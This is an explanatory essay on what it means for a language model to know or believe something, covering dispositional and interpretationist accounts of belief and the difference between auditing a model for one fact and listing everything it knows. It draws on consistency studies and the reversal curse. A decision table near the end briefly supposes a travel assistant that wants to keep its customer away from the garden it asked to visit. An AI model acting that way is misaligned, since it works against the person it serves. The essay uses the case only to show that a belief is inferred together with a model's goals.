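# What it means for a language model to know something, and whether its knowledge could be listed

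## What is being asked when we ask what a model knows?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known products built on such models. People talk about these programs much as they talk about one another, saying that a model knows organic chemistry, thinks a certain train runs on Sundays, or has no idea who won last night. Philosophers disagree about whether any of this is literally true. Their disagreement starts from an older, unsettled question about what it takes for a person to believe or know something. More recently, companies that release models have wanted a list of what a model knows, or at least a reliable way to find out whether it knows a particular thing. Whether either is possible depends partly on what knowing is.

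### How a language model produces text

The program contains a neural network, which consists of layers of simple arithmetic units joined by connections, each with a number called a weight. The network takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, and each layer revises that list based on the surrounding tokens. These temporary numbers are called activations. Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that the network finally outputs a conditional probability, P(next token | all the tokens so far), for every token in the vocabulary.

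Given the prompt "The Koraku-en garden is in the city of", a language model might assign a probability of 0.9 to "Okayama" and 0.1 to "Tokyo", if we treat each city's name as a single token and ignore all other tokens. The garden is in Okayama, in western Japan, but Tokyo has one with a nearly identical name, Koishikawa Korakuen, so the two are easy to confuse. The program draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. A setting called temperature, T, adjusts the probabilities by raising each to the power 1/T and rescaling. The odds on Okayama are nine to one at T = 1, 81 to one at T = 0.5 and three to one at T = 2. The same weights and prompt can therefore produce "Okayama" on one run and "Tokyo" on the next, and anyone who wants to say what the model believes has to decide how to interpret this variation.

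Training begins with pretraining, in which an automatic procedure adjusts the weights so that the network gives more probability to the token that actually came next, across trillions of words of text. This yields a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions. Developers turn it into an assistant by training it further on sample conversations and on responses that people have ranked. Many recent models also learn at this stage to write out their reasoning before they answer. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, while the activations last only as long as the network is processing a text. The file of weights contains no line that reads "Koraku-en is in Okayama".

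### Belief, knowledge and three accounts of believing

A proposition is what a declarative sentence expresses, and it can be true or false. "Koraku-en is in Okayama" and its Japanese translation express the same proposition. A propositional attitude is a state directed at a proposition. For example, a tourist can believe that the garden is open today, want it to be open, or suppose that it is while planning the afternoon. The attitude matters as much as the proposition. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, observes that a system that represents a war might believe that one has broken out or have war as its goal. We learn even less from finding the concepts "kill" and "humans" active inside a model, since "don't kill humans" contains both.

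Knowing something requires more than believing it. A model might believe that Koraku-en is in Tokyo, but it could not know this, because the claim is false. Philosophers disagree about what else knowledge requires besides truth. They also distinguish knowledge-that, or knowledge of a fact, from know-how, such as knowing how to prune a pine.

Someone asleep still believes that Paris is the capital of France. This is a stored belief, which is held but not currently active. An occurrent belief is active, as when the same person, planning a trip, judges that Paris is too far for a weekend. Chalmers locates a network's stored beliefs in its weights and its occurrent beliefs in its activations. "What does the model know?" is usually a question about what is stored. This makes it awkward to answer, because researchers mostly learn what the weights hold by running the model and watching what it does.

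Suppose a model answers "Okayama" when someone asks where Koraku-en is. Philosophers have three main accounts of what it would take for the model to believe this answer.

On the dispositional account, believing something means being disposed to act, answer and infer as if it were true. A model believes that Koraku-en is in Okayama if, besides saying so, it would direct a traveller to Okayama station, correct a guidebook that put the garden in Tokyo, and do likewise in an open-ended range of other cases.

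On the interpretationist account, a system has a belief if that belief is part of the best rationalising explanation of its behaviour. The model has the belief about Koraku-en if crediting it with that belief, along with other beliefs and some goals, makes better sense of its outputs as a whole than any rival explanation does.

On the representationalist account, believing something means having an internal representation with that content that plays the right causal role. The model believes the garden is in Okayama if something inside it represents the garden as being there and causes its answer. A second model that gave all the same answers without such a representation would lack the belief.

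Mixtures are possible: Goldstein and Levinstein ask for internal representations and dispositions to act together.

### Inventory and audit

Answering "Does this model know that Koraku-en is in Okayama?" takes an audit, which is a check of whether a model knows one thing named in advance. The broader question "What does this model know?" requires an inventory, a list meant to contain everything the model knows, made without choosing the questions beforehand.

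Chalmers's idea of thought logging is the nearest thing to an inventory in the philosophical literature. A thought logger would take a full computational description of an AI system and print a running list of its attitudes. His toy example is a chess program that has the goal of winning, gives 0.8 credence (degree of belief) to the proposition that moving the queen to f8 will win, and so acquires the goal of moving the queen there. Each entry follows a template that the philosopher David Lewis proposed in 1974: Karl believes, to degree d, at time t, the proposition that such-and-such a sentence expresses. Most existing tools fall well short of this. A standard probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect a particular piece of information in a model's activations. They have to choose that information first, so probes are suited to auditing a model for specific items.

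Developers have reasons to want both audits and inventories of a model's knowledge. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* lists the questions that drive such work: how to steer a model, when to deploy and trust it, and whether anyone can predict what it will do. An audit helps a developer who already has a particular worry, such as whether the model knows a certain step in making a nerve agent. An inventory would reveal knowledge that nobody had thought to worry about.

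For an inventory to be possible, a model's knowledge would have to meet four conditions.

1. The items must be separable. An entry for Koraku-en has to be something the model could have or lack without half the other entries changing too. If believing that the garden is in Okayama partly consists in believing a great deal about cities, gardens and Japan, the entry does not stand on its own.
2. There must be a finite number of items, or a finite rule that generates them. Chalmers notes that whoever believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q, so a model that believes Koraku-en is in Okayama also believes that it is in Okayama or on the Moon, and the list never ends. One remedy is to list only explicit beliefs, those with a stored representation of their own, and to leave the implicit ones, which follow readily from what is stored, to a rule.
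3. There must be a fact of the matter about whether each item belongs. A model that answers "Okayama" to one wording and "Tokyo" to another may have a weak belief, which a list could record as a matter of degree. Or there may be nothing that makes either entry correct.
4. There must be a way to check an entry that does not simply repeat the model's own answer. An atlas shows where the garden is, not whether the model believes it, and putting the same question again only produces the same sort of evidence. The check has to draw on something else, such as tasks in which the location matters though nobody asks for it, or the activations.

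An audit requires less because it concerns a single item, so the length of the list is irrelevant. It still requires a fact to find and an independent way of finding it.

### The denial that models believe anything

All of this matters only if models have beliefs to list. Chalmers describes the general form of the objection that they have none, which is that propositional attitudes such as belief require some X that AI systems lack. Candidates for X include understanding, communicative intentions and consciousness.

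*Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022), an early and much-cited paper, argues that a bare language model contains knowledge, as an encyclopedia does, without knowing anything. In its example, Alice asks her friend Bob and a question-answering program which country lies to the south of Rwanda, and both answer "Burundi". Bob knows that Alice is a person with a question, and he means to inform her. He could also look at a map, consult someone, or argue the point. The model at the core of the program only computes which words are likely to come next. Shanahan argues that knowing "Burundi" is likely to follow certain words is different from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. He compares it to knowing that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle", which isn't knowledge of any fact about the world.

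The nursery rhyme does show that predicting a word and knowing a fact are different things. It does not show that nothing which predicts words could also know facts. Millière and Buckner call the step from one to the other the redescription fallacy, and find two mistakes in it. It overlooks the later training, which aims at more than prediction, and it treats the objective that shaped a system as a complete account of what the system does. (Natural selection shaped people to leave descendants, and few conclude that leaving descendants is all people do.)

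Besides prediction, Shanahan's case depended on whether a system can check its words against the world, a point emphasized in the follow-up, *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024). There Shanahan disavows any metaphysical claim and explains that "Models do not literally have beliefs" was shorthand for a point about when the word is appropriate. The word originally applied to creatures that find things out and change what they do as a result. A person asked whether a pot is full, for example, walks over and looks. Shanahan thinks less caution is needed as a system gains image input, web retrieval, the ability to run code and finally a body. Ordinary assistants in 2026 have all of these except the body, so by Shanahan's standard the 2022 verdict now applies mainly to the bare network.

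Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words mean something on an occasion only if the speaker has suitable intentions, and that models have none. On their view, someone who sees a shape in the window, takes it for the animal and says "a bat is stuck in the window" has said something about an animal, even if everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Likewise, "Korakuen" is the name of two gardens, and a model's sentence using it is about neither unless something in the model settles which one is meant. A speaker need not be able to put such an intention into words. In the bat case, it is enough that a thought about the animal explains the utterance. Hattangadi and Schoubye hold that models lack even this, because the letters "bat" get the same vector whichever thing is meant, training rewards only predicting tokens, and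 random sampling lets a model give inconsistent answers to one question.

The point about vectors is true only where text enters the network. As Millière and Buckner describe the architecture, a token's vector starts out generic and each layer refines it by context, so "bat" the animal and "bat" the cricket bat can have different vectors in later layers. Hattangadi and Schoubye can reply that any set of vectors admits many interpretations, but so does any pattern of firing neurons. They therefore need to explain what fixes meaning in people and is missing in models. Their appeal to training is meant to do this, but it depends on the inference that Millière and Buckner reject.

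The complaint about inconsistency is an instance of what *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) calls the "robustness strategy", which argues against attributing a mind to a system by showing that its humanlike behaviour is not robust. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) took 500 cases in each of three domains, one of them screening patients for kidney disease. They put 16 differently framed questions and decisions about each case to a range of models, sampling at temperature 1. They then tested whether a single number per case, read as a degree of belief, could predict answers they had held back. For highly capable models, the predictions put the answers in the right order roughly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, and for weaker models much less often. Smolin and Wilder do not claim to have settled what belief is, but random sampling evidently does not prevent a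 model's answers from being consistent with one another.

Even if the deniers are right, we could still list what a reader could learn from the model. Hattangadi and Schoubye grant that readers can gain knowledge from a model's outputs. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, likewise takes the outputs to be literally meaningless, and explains their usefulness as a kind of make-believe in which people treat them as meaningful.

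The remaining candidate is consciousness, which the philosopher John Searle made a condition of any genuine mental content. Shevlin (2026), *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, does not refute this view but gives a fair reason to set it aside at the start: psychologists routinely attribute unconscious attitudes to people, and they explain insect behaviour in psychological terms without first deciding whether insects are conscious.

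### Two ways round the dispute

In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel holds that consciousness matters to belief. He thinks believing something includes being disposed to have certain experiences, such as surprise if it turns out to be false, so he counts a system with no experiences as at best an in-between case. Because he expects no agreement soon on which machines are conscious, he proposes a second concept, belief*, which includes all the same dispositions except those to have experiences.

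A language model meets his conditions for believing* that the garden Koraku-en is in Okayama if it behaves as follows. It consistently outputs that Koraku-en is in Okayama when asked. It frequently outputs the same thing, or text that fits it, when the location is relevant to something else, such as an itinerary. It rarely outputs a denial or a profession of ignorance. When the location and its other beliefs* plainly imply something that matters to the text that follows, it commonly draws the conclusion. This behavior stays fairly stable unless new evidence turns up.

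Schwitzgebel judged that the models of early 2025 met the conditions in cases of common knowledge, such as the capital of France, but failed them in many others. Asked in March of that year which element sits two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered iron, then listed the elements in order and concluded that it was cobalt. Newer models are steadier, but the difficulty he drew from such cases applies to any model, because no sharp line separates beliefs* from unstable responding. He recommends attributing beliefs* whenever doing so is good enough for the purpose at hand, and he expects people to stop pronouncing the asterisk. His advice works for a user but is harder to apply when compiling a list, because each entry must be either included or left out.

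Chalmers takes a similar route with generalised propositional attitudes, states that play the role of beliefs and goals in explaining a system without requiring that it have a mind. In a later version of the idea, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers attributes quasi-beliefs to the systems people chat with. In the passages quoted in Congdon's *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), Chalmers defines quasi-belief exactly as interpretationists define belief, but stipulates this as the meaning of a new term rather than proposing a theory of belief.

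The generalised attitudes are broader than belief*. They include map-like states, such as a mouse's sense of where things are, which complicate a list because no single sentence captures their content. A system also needs very little to have a generalised attitude. Chalmers accepts that a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has 70 as its goal. A list of the thermostat's attitudes would therefore have two entries, and an engineer could check both by opening the case. Stipulating these attitudes lets us set aside whether a language model has a mind, but it leaves open whether anyone could list and check the model's attitudes in the same way.

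## What if believing is being disposed to act and answer in certain ways?

On the dispositional account, a belief consists in what its owner would do, say and infer in various situations, so nobody needs to look inside the system to find one. This suits the study of language models, because researchers can give them as many prompts as they like. But there is no end to the possible situations, and a model may respond as a believer would in some of them and not in others.

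### Ryle's skater and Schwitzgebel's fridge

The account goes back to *The Concept of Mind* (1949), in which the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle described a skater who believes that the ice is dangerously thin. The skater says so, objects when others deny it and draws conclusions from it. He also skates warily, shudders, pictures accidents and warns people. Ryle thought that believing was being prone to do all these things, and that philosophers were wrong to look for one characteristic process behind them. He called the exercises of such dispositions "indefinitely heterogeneous" (quoted in *Ryle and Behaviorism*, 2012).

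Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, makes this idea more precise. Every belief has a stereotype, the cluster of dispositions that people tend to associate with it. The stereotype for believing that there is beer in the fridge includes behavioural dispositions, such as saying so when asked and going to the fridge for a beer; felt ones, such as surprise at finding the fridge empty; and cognitive ones, such as concluding that there is beer in the house. Someone has the belief if they match the stereotype to an appropriate degree and in appropriate respects. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient, and what counts as appropriate depends on why we want to know.

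These dispositions all hold only "other things equal". Joe knows about the beer but is stingy, so he offers his thirsty guest nothing and denies having any beer. Schwitzgebel excuses the lapse because it is no evidence of how Joe will behave once the guest has gone. If Joe denied having beer with no wish to lie and no misunderstanding, we would conclude that he didn't realise it was there. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel adds that excuses must have limits, since otherwise we could defend any attribution of belief by excusing every counterexample. His rough test is to reject an excuse if accepting it would make the generalisation useless.

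If a language model doesn't say where Koraku-en is because its operator has forbidden it to discuss locations, it has the same kind of excuse as Joe. A model that wrongly answers "Tokyo" whenever the question is in French has no obvious excuse, although its lapse is just as narrow. That lapse matters only if someone is going to use the model in French.

### In-between cases

Some people have only some of the dispositions in a cluster, and nothing excuses the missing ones. Ellen learned Spanish at school and will agree that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine. Yet when she speaks, she correctly treats words like "anarquista" as masculine where the sense requires it. It is fair to say that she believes the rule if we want to know which side she would take in an argument about Spanish grammar, but not if we want to know whether she will make mistakes when speaking. Schwitzgebel holds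 that she is in between believing and not believing, and that once we have described what she is disposed to do, there is no further fact about what she really believes.

This is different from being unsure. Someone who is 60 per cent confident of a rule will hedge whenever it comes up, whereas Ellen is confident of it in one setting and confidently departs from it in another. Forgetting can work the same way. Schwitzgebel describes gradually forgetting the phone number of his old apartment. At first he could recite it, later he needed a prompt, and he expected that eventually he would only be able to pick it out from a set of options. A single confidence level would not capture that he might be certain of the number with a prompt and unable to recall it without one.

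### Superficialism and what follows for language models

Schwitzgebel calls his position superficialism. He holds that whether someone believes something depends entirely on facts near the surface, and that the machinery underneath matters only because it supports those facts. He compares belief to a personality trait. Extraverts have brains that make them outgoing, but being an extravert means only being disposed to act, feel and think in outgoing ways.

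Schwitzgebel's practical argument concerns two friends, Trina and Jordan. Trina believes that plaid dungarees are hideous. Jordan has all the same dispositions but very different internal machinery, so we invent a word and say that he "schmelieves" it. Anyone buying birthday presents would want a word that covers both friends, and Schwitzgebel thinks "believe" already is that word, or should be. The argument works for choosing presents, but it is weaker for a developer who wants to correct a model's mistake or predict its behaviour in situations unlike any yet tested, because two systems that have matched so far may behave differently there, and examining their machinery may show how.

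If superficialism is right, a language model's architecture alone cannot show that it lacks beliefs. A behaviourist who thinks that belief requires bodily action would still deny beliefs to a model that only handles text, but not to a robot. Schwitzgebel imagines a nursing robot that has put pills in a drawer. Someone moves them while it is away. At pill time the robot rolls to the old drawer, tells people that the pills are there, and starts searching when it finds the drawer empty. People will naturally say that it thought the pills were in the drawer, and saying so will help them predict what it does next. If the robot has no experiences, Schwitzgebel would call this belief* rather than belief.

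Schwitzgebel found that ChatGPT 4.5 fell short even of belief* about whether waffles are better than eggs. It sometimes preferred one, sometimes the other, and sometimes declined to choose. This is like Ellen's case, except that she follows a recognisable pattern.

Ludwig's lecture slides, *Dispositionalism, Yay!*, use language models to argue against the representationalist account of belief. Models assert that Paris is the capital of France, draw inferences from it and correct people who deny it, yet according to Ludwig they store no discrete representation with that content. Ludwig concludes that if models believe it, belief doesn't require such a representation. The argument depends on the network having no such representation, which the model's answers cannot establish. A representation need not be a readable line in the file of weights.

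### Stored beliefs and dispositions to form them

If someone who has visited Koraku-en is asked whether the garden is more than ten metres from the Eiffel Tower, she will say yes at once, though she has probably never thought about it before. Did she already believe it, or did she form the belief when she was asked?

In *Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe* (1994), the philosopher Robert Audi distinguishes a dispositional belief, which is already stored, from a disposition to believe, which is only a readiness to form a belief when the question arises. The visitor has a stored belief that Koraku-en is in Okayama but, on Audi's view, only a readiness to believe that it is more than ten metres from the Eiffel Tower. She would say "yes" if asked about either, so her answer doesn't show whether she already held the belief.

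Conversely, a stored belief can fail to produce the usual response. Rose and Schaffer (2012), in *Knowledge Entails Dispositional Belief*, discuss Kate, who has memorised the date of Queen Elizabeth's death for an exam. When the teacher announces that one minute remains, Kate panics and her mind goes blank. She writes "1603", feeling that she is guessing. Rose and Schaffer argue that she still has the stored belief and that panic masks it, much as careful packing stops a fragile glass from breaking when struck. They count more as belief than Audi does, including arithmetical truths that a person has never considered, as long as they are available to her. They therefore allow that an ordinary adult may have infinitely many stored beliefs.

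Audi's distinction is hard to apply to language models. A model can say whether almost any six-digit number is odd, but training is unlikely to have stored a separate belief about each. When a model reasons in writing before it answers, it may have only just worked out the correct answer. Asking for an immediate answer doesn't rule this out, because the network still computes a good deal between reading the question and producing the first token. A better sign of a stored belief is that the model uses the information when nobody has raised it, for instance by putting Koraku-en on the Okayama day of an itinerary. Even then, it might have worked out the location while writing the itinerary.

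### Three ways to count a fact as known

Researchers who need a yes or no usually look at answers to questions, which are a small part of the cluster. For simplicity, suppose the program always picks the most probable token, so each prompt x has one answer, M(x). Let a be the correct answer. If we set aside whatever else knowledge may require, three definitions are natural.

1. **Some prompt.** The model knows the fact if at least one admissible prompt elicits it: there is an x in X such that M(x) = a. X is the set of admissible prompts, which must not give the answer away.
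2. **Every paraphrase.** The model knows the fact if every rewording of the question elicits it: M(x) = a for all x in P, where P is the set of paraphrases.
3. **A stated share.** The model knows the fact if it answers correctly on a large enough share of prompts: Pr(M(x) = a) ≥ t, where x is a random draw from a specified distribution D and t is a threshold that the researcher states.

Gong, Huang and Liang (2025), in *From Parameters to Prompts*, use a some-prompt definition. They write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and answer, such as (Koraku-en, is in the city of, Okayama). The model knows this fact if and only if it predicts "Okayama" after "Koraku-en is in the city of" when that phrase follows some text containing none of the triple's three parts. In practice, they try prompts that include a few solved examples and count the fact as known if any of them works.

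Even if the prompt can't contain the answer, it can still spell it out letter by letter, as in "O-k-a-y-a-m-a". And since the prompt can be any string of tokens, some prompt will probably push a model towards almost any answer, including "Tokyo".

Now suppose that a researcher puts the question about Koraku-en in ten different wordings, and the model answers "Okayama" to seven of them.

| Definition | Result | Does the model know? |
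|---|---|---|
| Some prompt | 7 successes, 1 needed | Yes |
| Every paraphrase | 7 successes, 10 needed | No |
| Stated share, equal weights, t = 0.6 | 0.70 | Yes |
| Stated share, equal weights, t = 0.8 | 0.70 | No |
| Stated share, weighted by use, t = 0.8 | 0.84 | Yes |

In the last row, each of the seven successful wordings makes up 12 per cent of the questions that real users ask, and the three unsuccessful ones together make up the remaining 16 per cent. All the rows describe the same model and differ only in the definition, the weights given to the wordings and the threshold.

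With random sampling, the result can also vary from run to run. Suppose that all ten wordings give "Okayama" a probability of 0.9. The model would then get all ten right in about 35 per cent of runs (0.9 to the tenth power). Under the every-paraphrase definition, it would seem to know where the garden is only in those runs.

None of the definitions is wrong. Someone worried that a model might reveal a dangerous recipe has reason to use the some-prompt definition, because a single success could do harm. A hospital that wants dependable answers about drug doses would lean towards the every-paraphrase definition. The stated-share definition is closest to Schwitzgebel's account, since it allows for degrees and makes the purpose explicit through the choice of D and t. All three leave out how the model uses the information when no one asks for it.

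### How uneven the dispositions are

Verdicts like these would rarely differ if models gave the same response to every wording, but early models did not. In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (2021), Elazar and colleagues wrote 328 fill-in-the-blank patterns for 38 relations, such as where a person was born, with several paraphrases for each relation. BERT-large, a model that fills in missing words, gave matching answers for about 61 per cent of paraphrase pairs.

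Gong and colleagues show how much the prompt could still matter in small models released in 2024. They trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B further on facts it already knew by their definition, and another copy on facts it didn't know. On plain test questions of the same type, the first copy answered 40.3 per cent correctly and the second 28.3 per cent. They then changed only the test prompt, adding solved examples or asking for step-by-step reasoning. The scores rose to 43.5 and 41.6 per cent, which narrowed the gap from 12 points to 2. A list made from the plain questions would have shown the second copy knowing much less than the first, although it was already disposed to give many of the missing answers to a differently worded prompt.

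Strong current models seem steadier, since Smolin and Wilder could predict their answers from a single degree of belief per case. We would expect this of a model that is merely unsure, and would be surprised to see it in one that resembled Ellen. But those questions called for judgments about particular cases, and a model could answer them steadily and still have patchy recall of obscure facts.

The best-known gap in recall is the reversal curse, in which a model gives B when asked about A but fails to give A when asked about B. Berglund and colleagues, who named it in *The Reversal Curse* (2023), asked GPT-4 to name the parents of celebrities, and it succeeded 79 per cent of the time. When they took the pairs it got right, gave it the parent's name and asked for the child, it succeeded 33 per cent of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary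 Lee Pfeiffer's son. Models could reverse the relation when the original statement was in the prompt, so they could make the inference. They failed because they could not get from the parent's name to the fact.

In *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025), Nie and colleagues still found the gap when they tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on pairs of adjacent lines from famous Chinese poems. Given one line, GPT-4o produced the next about 83 per cent of the time, but the previous one only about 34 per cent. Their own model, which does not write strictly from left to right, did worse than GPT-4o going forwards but lost only about 6 points going backwards. This suggests that the curse comes partly from the usual way of building and training models. Training data matters too, since Lampinen and colleagues, in *On the Generalization of Language Models from In-Context Learning and Finetuning* (2025),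 reduced such failures by having a model draw inferences from its training texts and adding them to the training data. Models that reason before answering can also get round the problem by running through likely sons and checking who each one's mother is.

People also find it easier to recite a poem forwards than backwards, and we still say they know it. The celebrity case is harder to dismiss, because "Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother" and "Tom Cruise is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son" mean much the same thing. A list of propositions would include them as a single entry, but GPT-4 had only half of the dispositions that would go with it.

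### Two objections

Critics complain that dispositions do not explain behaviour. In the version that Ludwig sets out, a blow and the structure of the glass explain why it breaks, and its fragility adds nothing. Saying that a model answered "Okayama" because it was disposed to is no more informative. Schwitzgebel replies that "the glass broke because it was fragile" is a perfectly good explanation. It is a good explanation because it rules out a blow, such as one from a sledgehammer, that would have broken a sturdy glass too. Likewise, saying that a model believes the garden is in Okayama tells us more than that it was disposed to give that one answer, because it connects the answer to the model's itineraries and its corrections of guidebooks.

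The reply leaves out some things that people want explained. In a classic card-sorting experiment that Ludwig mentions, people told to pick out "spades and clubs" were faster and more accurate than people told to pick out "non-diamonds and non-hearts", although these are the same cards. A dispositionalist can add the difference in speed to the description of each group, but explaining it seems to require something about how people represent the two instructions. Similarly, the account lets us describe the reversal curse accurately but gives us no reason to expect it.

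The other objection is that people can hide what they believe or feel. A Muscovite in 1937 who thinks that Stalin's purges are wrong may say and do exactly what a loyal supporter would. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined "super-spartans", who feel pain but never show it. If belief and pain are patterns of behaviour, the Muscovite seems to support the purges and the super-spartans seem to feel no pain. Schwitzgebel's blog post *Why I Evince No Worry about Super-Spartans* (2017) answers with a planet called PureWater, whose inhabitants use membranes and beams of radiation to keep anything from dissolving. Salt would still be soluble there, because a disposition shows itself only when nothing interferes. Schwitzgebel can also appeal to dispositions to think and feel certain things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), the Muscovite's opinion lies partly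 in what he says silently to himself and the disapproval he privately feels.

A dispositionalist can't give that second reply for a language model unless the model has experiences. Otherwise, the dispositionalist can only say that the model would respond differently if nothing interfered, and it is unclear what counts as interference. If an instruction in the prompt makes a model say that Koraku-en is in Tokyo, we can delete the instruction and ask again. But if a developer has trained the model to say "Tokyo" in every context, there may be no ordinary prompt that gets it to say "Okayama", even if a little further training would. A dispositionalist could call this a masked belief, like Kate's, or only a readiness to acquire the belief. Schwitzgebel's limit on excuses favours the second description, because a belief that no ordinary prompt will reveal doesn't help us predict what the model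 will do.

### What a list of dispositions would contain

Of the four conditions for an inventory, separability is the hardest for this account to meet. A model that directs a traveller to Okayama station does so because of where it thinks the garden is, which station it thinks is nearest, and its goal of being helpful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this difficulty for dispositionalists to Roderick Chisholm in 1957 and gives the example of rain. Believing that it will rain leads someone to take an umbrella only if they also think umbrellas keep off water and don't want to get wet. Schwitzgebel mentions other beliefs and desires when he describes a disposition, because he isn't trying to define belief in other terms. Doing the same is a problem for someone compiling a list, since each entry then refers to others. The same directions would also support an entry placing Koraku-en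 in western Japan.

The list would have no natural end either. Schwitzgebel points out that we can say roughly how someone would act if they believed Ed's bowling ball was full of custard, though hardly anyone has ever considered the idea. A model's weights and the program that runs them form a finite rule that generates all of its responses. But the rule produces an answer only when given a prompt, so someone still has to decide what to ask.

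For a given prompt and settings, there is a definite probability that the model will say "Okayama". A researcher could record that it did so for seven of ten wordings, and note which seven. To turn this record into "believes" or "doesn't believe", the researcher must choose how much weight to give each wording and how often the model must say "Okayama" to count as believing it. In an in-between case, nothing about the model makes one choice correct.

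The account's main strength is that it lets researchers check what a model believes. If belief is a pattern of dispositions, then planning an itinerary or correcting a guidebook is part of believing that the garden is in Okayama, so a researcher who tests these things is testing the belief itself. This makes an audit feasible. The auditor specifies the fact, the range of prompts and tasks, and the share of successes required, and then runs the tests. The result doesn't establish how the model would respond to prompts outside that range, but it provides more evidence than the model's own claim to know the fact.

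An inventory would need a way to divide a model's responses into separate beliefs without someone first choosing the questions. Curry (2023) argues in *Why dispositionalism needs interpretivism* that dispositionalism has no principled way of its own to tell one belief from another, and that it must either borrow one from a theory of the internal processes behind behavior or be combined with the interpretationist account.

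## What if a model believes whatever best explains its behaviour?

Interpretationists consider all of a model's behaviour and credit the model with whichever set of beliefs and goals makes the best sense of it. This would supply the division into separate beliefs that Curry finds missing from dispositionalism. When a model sends a traveller to Okayama station, for example, it shows one disposition, and a dispositionalist still has to say which belief that disposition belongs to. On the interpretationist view, however, each belief depends on the rest of the set, including the goals.

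### Interpreting a stranger

The approach owes much to radical interpretation, a thought experiment by the American philosopher Donald Davidson. An interpreter arrives among people whose language she doesn't know. It is raining, and one of them says "Es regnet". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, Davidson lets her assume that the speaker holds this sentence true. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas explain in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson* that she can know this before she knows what the sentence means. But the speaker holds it true partly because of what the words mean and partly because of what he believes about the weather, and she knows neither. She therefore follows Davidson's principle of charity and assumes that the speaker is rational and has beliefs and desires much like her own, so he has probably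 noticed the rain. She guesses that "Es regnet" is true when it is raining, then checks the guess on other days and against other sentences that use the same words.

Davidson's interpreter has only behaviour to work from. In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) gives the interpreter every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his internal workings and his whole physical history. The interpreter must work out Karl's beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his sentences from these facts. Lewis imagined an all-knowing interpreter to ask how the physical facts determine the mental ones, not to propose a practical method. Chalmers observes that the task is less fanciful with AI, because researchers can know nearly everything about a network's weights, activations and inputs.

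Lewis lists six principles that a correct interpretation should more or less satisfy, and two of them matter most here. The rationalisation principle requires Karl's beliefs and desires to give him good reasons for what he does. More exactly, he should take whichever available action has the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values he puts on its possible outcomes, each weighted by how probable he thinks it is. Lewis's principle of charity requires Karl to believe what we would have believed in his place, including any mistakes his evidence would have led us to make. A language model's training text is the nearest thing it has to a life history of evidence. If most of the pages in it put "Korakuen" in Tokyo, the principle of charity gives us reason to credit the model with the same mistake.

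Lewis thought that Davidson relied too much on speech. He preferred to work out Karl's beliefs and desires from all his behaviour, treating speech as just one kind, and then assign meanings to his sentences. A chatbot does little except produce sentences, so it provides less evidence for this method than Karl would, though a model that also books tickets or edits files provides more.

Lewis's interpreter can see inside Karl, but these two principles depend only on Karl's behaviour and the evidence he has encountered. Interpretationists therefore don't require a belief to correspond to any particular state inside the believer.

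### The intentional stance and real patterns

The philosopher Daniel Dennett called an everyday version of this procedure the intentional stance. DeVita quotes his description of it in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*. First we decide to treat something as a rational agent. Then we work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, and what it ought to want. Finally, we predict that it will do whatever would further those goals if those beliefs were true.

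Are beliefs found this way real, or only a convenient fiction? Dennett's answer in "Real Patterns" (1991) starts with grids of black and white dots. We could record such a grid dot by dot, or describe it as a row of stripes and list the few dots that don't fit. If the second description is shorter, the stripes are a real pattern, even though they are imperfect and some people may not see them. The same goes for a record of a thousand conversations in which a model discusses Japanese gardens. "It believes that Koraku-en is in Okayama and tries to be helpful", together with a list of exceptions, may be far shorter than the transcripts. We can also use this description to predict the next conversation, which we can't do with the transcripts alone.

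Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, say that such an explanation should predict accurately, do so in a wide range of circumstances that we can specify independently, and make predictions that are easy to derive. The explanation that someone bought a coffee because she wanted one does well on all three. We can predict, without any cell biology, that she won't want another after several cups and may want one tomorrow.

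### Why beliefs come as a package

A customer in Tokyo asks a travel assistant, built on a language model, for a ticket to see the garden Koraku-en. The assistant can book either a train to Okayama or a local ticket within Tokyo, and it books the train. Let p be the assistant's degree of belief that the garden is in Okayama, and suppose the assistant is certain that the garden is in one of the two cities. We can draw different conclusions about p from the booking, depending on what else we assume.

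| What we assume about the assistant | What the booking shows |
|---|---|
| It wants the customer to reach the garden and ignores the fare | p is above 0.5 |
| It wants the customer to reach the garden, but the Okayama fare counts half as much as the visit | p is above 0.75 |
| It wants to keep the customer away from the garden | p is below 0.5 |
| It wants the customer to reach the garden, but believes that the labels on the two tickets are swapped | p is below 0.5 |

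The second row follows if the visit is worth 1, the Okayama fare costs 0.5 and the local fare costs nothing. The Okayama ticket then has an expected value of p − 0.5 and the local one 1 − p, so Okayama is the better choice only if p is above 0.75. If we change the assumed goal or one other belief, the entry for the garden's location also changes.

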